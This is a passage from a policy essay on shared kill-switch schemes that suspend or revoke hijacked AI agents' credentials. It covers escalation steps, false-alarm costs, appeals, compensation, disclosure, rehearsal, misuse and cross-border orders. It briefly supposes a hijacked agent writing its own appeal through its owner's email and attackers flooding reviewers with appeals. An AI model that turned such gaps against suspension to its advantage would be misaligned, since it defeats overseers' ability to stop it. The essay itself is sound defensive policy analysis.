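| Extended suspension | A person at the issuer | Every credential the agent is known to hold there | Up to 24 hours |
| Revocation | Two people at the issuer | The same credentials | Permanently |
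| Wider suspension | Senior staff, with an outside reviewer | A customer's whole account, or a model | Until the next daily review |

This scheme combines the circuit-breakers and escalating measures that Gruetzemacher distinguishes. The 15-minute suspension is a circuit-breaker, which triggers automatically and is easy to reset. The later steps are escalating measures, each of which needs authorisation and stays in place until responders have verified that it is safe to lift. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, such as cutting off power, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

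California legislators considered a similar sequence for chatbots. The PAUSE Act, which did not pass, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot would have stayed silent until a human moderator reviewed the conversation, according to Perez.

At 15 minutes each, reviewing 1,010 alarms a day would take about 250 hours, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. A hundred companies could manage that between them, but only if the alarms arrived evenly. In a real attack the alarms would arrive together, and some suspensions would expire before anyone had reviewed them. An agent that kept quiet for 15 minutes might then get its access back. In such a case, the issuer could let reviewers extend a batch of suspensions at once, provided a person gives a reason.

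**How much to cut off.** *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) recommends that policymakers ask which measure would stop the incident with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. For a hijacked agent, the measure is usually revoking one credential. Cutting off the whole customer makes sense if the customer is running the attack, or if nobody can tell which of its agents is responsible. Cutting off a model affects everyone who uses it, but may be justified if the fault lies in the model.

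A provider can revoke access selectively only if it has prepared to. The June order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody. Similarly, a provider that gives all of a customer's agents one shared key couldn't revoke that key for one agent without cutting off the others.

An issuer can also leave a credential working with fewer permissions. Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's scope instead of revoking its credential when a complete stop would cause serious loss. An agent that pays invoices, for example, might still be allowed to read them but not pay them.

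The objection to automatic suspension is that 15 minutes can be too long for a hospital or bank. A hospital's agent may be checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and a bank's agent may be settling payments that other banks are waiting for. At the assumed false-alarm rate, a hospital with 50 agents would have one wrongly suspended about every 20 days. If a software update made all 50 behave unusually, they could all be suspended at once.

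Exempting critical services from revocation would make a hospital's keys the best ones to steal. It would be safer to let those services register their critical agents in advance and choose a milder first step. For example, the issuer might block new types of request but allow routine ones, and phone a named person at the hospital before doing more. The hospital would also need a way to work without the agent. McEachran (2026) likewise argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations need a plan for a shutdown, since one could disrupt daily operations around the world.

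That reduces the danger without removing it. If the agent really is hijacked, a few minutes of continued access could hurt patients too. No rule can guarantee that a hospital will avoid both cutting off an agent that is working properly and leaving a hijacked one connected.

### Must the recipient act?

Requiring every member to suspend the account is fast and makes the outcome predictable for the sender. It also means that no member gains customers by being slow. The argument for letting members refuse is that they know their customers better than the sender does, and that refusal limits the damage if a sender is hacked or mistaken.

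South Korea's law requires companies and users to obey a shutdown request unless they have "good cause" not to. This middle course would suit credentials. Under a similar rule, a member would have to either apply the 15-minute suspension or refuse within a few minutes and give a reason, such as a danger to life or a credential that does not exist. The member could still choose whether to extend the suspension or revoke the credential.

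"Good cause" would need a definition, because a member could otherwise refuse whenever the customer was large. The scheme could publish how often each member refused and ask the neutral body to examine the refusals afterwards. This would come too late to help in the current emergency, but it might make later refusals less likely.

### Appeals

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company's first appeal fails if the government doesn't answer it in time. The opposite default would be fairer for an automatic suspension, with access returning unless a person extends the block. Otherwise an issuer could keep an innocent customer cut off by doing nothing.

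An attacker could exploit that default by flooding the reviewers with appeals so that they miss their deadlines. Letting reviewers extend suspensions in batches would help with this too. A hijacked agent might also write an appeal, because many agents can read and send their owner's email. The issuer should confirm appeals through a channel the agent can't access, such as a phone number the customer registered before the incident.

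People other than the customer may need to appeal. If an agent used a stranger's token, revoking it also cuts off the stranger, whose only mistake was leaking it. If a supplier's agent stops working, a hospital that depends on it may suffer more than the supplier does. The stranger and the hospital might not be notified unless the rules require it, as the Kill Switch Act does for users of an AI system.

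A shared mechanism would also need rules for restoring access. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift containment before removing the threat, they will have to start again. Sobel would require a data centre to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it reopened. Anthropic's models came back in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1 after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the demonstrated method. For a single agent, a staged return might mean new credentials with narrow permissions for a day, followed by full access.

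### Who pays for mistakes?

The sender, the issuer, the customer or a common fund could bear the loss from a false revocation or suspension. Making the sender pay discourages careless warnings but would also discourage a small victim from reporting a large company's agent. Making the issuer pay encourages careful review but gives the issuer a reason to refuse to act. Leaving the loss with the customer is cheap and simple, and many customers would probably accept a few lost minutes in return for protection from everybody else's agents. A common fund spreads the cost but weakens everyone's reason to avoid errors.

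If each false suspension in the example cost the customer $100, losses would total about $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. Divided among 100 members, that is $365,000 each, which is trivial for a large cloud host but could ruin a small one. The scheme would pay about $10,500 for honest customers' losses for each misbehaving agent it caught. That looks worth the money to stop an agent that is about to copy a company's customer records, but not one that is sending unwanted messages.

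A fund could collect contributions in proportion to each member's false alarms. This would give members a financial reason to improve their detectors, while a victim who sent one honest warning would pay almost nothing. Members who followed the rules in good faith would owe nothing beyond their contributions, but a member who knowingly sent a false warning would pay the full loss. US law gives companies more protection for sharing threat information than for acting on it, so issuers might need legislation before they could rely on the promised protection.

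Contracts can settle part of the question in advance. Blycha and colleagues suggest a clause that fixes the damages for a given kind of loss, so that the two sides would not have to argue about what 15 minutes were worth. The clause binds only the parties to the contract, so it would not compensate the hospital in the example.

Governments have given less thought to compensation. The Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause. Sobel's amendment lets the High Court order compensation, but only where officials have used enforcement powers, such as closing a building because they suspect its operator is breaking the rules. An operator that immediately obeyed a mistaken shutdown order would have no equivalent right under the amendment, although it might have other remedies in court. A compensation rule should not leave companies worse off for cooperating.

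### What to record and publish

Each member should record every request, the evidence for it, who decided, what stopped working and when access returned. It is less clear how much of this should be published. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI systems, with every suspension and revocation published in logs that outsiders can verify. Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the same current status. A hospital could check a supplier's agent before relying on it, and an insurer could charge more for an agent with a poor history.

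Publishing emergency suspensions at once reveals to the attacker which credentials the responders have found. It can also damage an honest company's reputation, since about 99 per cent of the suspended agents in the example did nothing wrong. The scheme could instead give regulators and outside auditors immediate access and publish the details later, leaving out mistaken suspensions unless the customer agreed to include them. It could also publish monthly statistics on each member's requests, refusals, false alarms and response times.

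Governments should also have to explain their orders. Sobel's amendment would give ministers seven days to report a shutdown and its reasons to Parliament, and require them to seek a debate. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the evidence justified the order.

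### How often to rehearse

A shared mechanism will probably fail in an emergency if its members never use it at other times. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to hold regular exercises, like the drills that Somani and colleagues recommend, and to have a secure channel for receiving orders. It doesn't specify how often to hold the exercises, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't require any.

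How often members should rehearse depends on what they are testing. If a connection to one member breaks at a random moment, a daily automatic test on a dummy account finds the fault after 12 hours on average, while a quarterly test takes about six weeks. The daily test costs almost nothing, and the research network EGI has long run one. Exercises with people are more expensive, so they might take place every three months, with at least one a year at a weekend and without warning. Members should measure how long the suspension takes to reach every server, not only whether somebody answers the telephone.

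Once a year, the exercise should include a restoration, a false alarm at a hospital or bank, and a company outside the scheme, because these cases would require staff to make decisions that no automatic test covers.

### Misuse

A model developer could use the scheme to interrupt a rival's customers, and a high rate of false alarms would help to hide the abuse. If 99 per cent of an honest detector's alarms are false, a malicious sender's record looks no worse than an honest one's. The abuse would be easier to see in how a sender's false alarms are distributed among companies. A rival that runs 20 per cent of the scheme's agents should receive roughly 20 per cent of them. If it receives 60 per cent, the neutral body should ask why, although there may be an innocent explanation, such as the rival's agents doing unusual work.

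When the sender and the target compete, the scheme could also require a second approval, from the neutral body, for a suspension to last beyond the first 15 minutes. Blycha and colleagues' design has a similar rule, which lets a contract require approval from two separately run systems before a certain kind of act goes ahead.

**Political pressure.** A government might ask providers to suspend a newspaper's research agent, or every agent working for an opposition party, and call it an emergency. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the government has identified as likely to break the law, or merely the provider's terms of service. A formal order would still need a listed incident, but once companies had this ability, officials could also ask informally. The best protection is probably to reject any request that does not describe a specific harmful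 act by a specific agent, whoever sends it. Publishing the number of government requests would show how heavily officials were using the scheme, but not whether each request was fair.

**Small firms.** A small company may have nobody available to answer an appeal overnight, and so stay offline longer than a large one under the same rules. It also has less money for detectors and for contributions to the fund. The Kill Switch Act directs the government to consider the burden on small businesses when it decides which companies to cover. In a voluntary scheme, a small provider could join by giving an emergency contact and agreeing to suspend accounts by hand, instead of building its own connection.

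Foreign users also risk losing access because of their nationality. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, regardless of what they had used the models for. A scheme based on what an agent did would not need its owner's nationality, and the rules could forbid members from using it as evidence.

### Orders from other countries

The UK government rejected a national kill switch in September 2026. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The reasoning was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

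This is a strong argument against blocking a model in one country, but a weaker one against revocation. When an issuer cancels a token, the token should stop working wherever the agent is running. The difficulty is getting an issuer abroad to act.

By October the UK government was seeking different, wider powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports a proposed clause that would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If several countries claimed such reach, one government could order a provider to suspend an agent while another ordered it to keep serving that agent. A shared scheme could not resolve that conflict, but it could set a clear default. Members would treat a foreign government's request as a warning and judge it on the evidence, unless the law where they operate required more.

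Limits on sharing information could slow even an undisputed warning. The UK's plans would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Japan and India are in none of these groups, so if a British authority discovered that an agent was using keys from a Japanese cloud host, it might be unable to tell the host directly. Companies could avoid some of these limits by warning each other, which is another reason not to run the scheme through a government.

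### Providers that decline to join

Some providers will stay out of a shared mechanism because of the cost, because they distrust the other members, or because their customers value a service that outsiders can't interrupt. Members could refuse to connect with them, and a large platform such as GitHub or Salesforce has enough influence to make that threat work. But cutting those providers off would immediately hurt their honest customers to prevent an emergency that may never happen. It would also let the largest members decide who can do business.

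Incentives are a better first step. Protection from lawsuits could be limited to members, and large customers could require membership in their contracts, as many already require security certificates. A platform could ask every connected service for an emergency contact and leave the rest optional.

Law could reach companies that no incentive would persuade. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone can halt it, and an emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. These measures would apply only in the countries that adopted them, so a provider that wanted to attract customers who fear being cut off could move elsewhere. Members would then have to decide how much access to give agents that connect from its machines.
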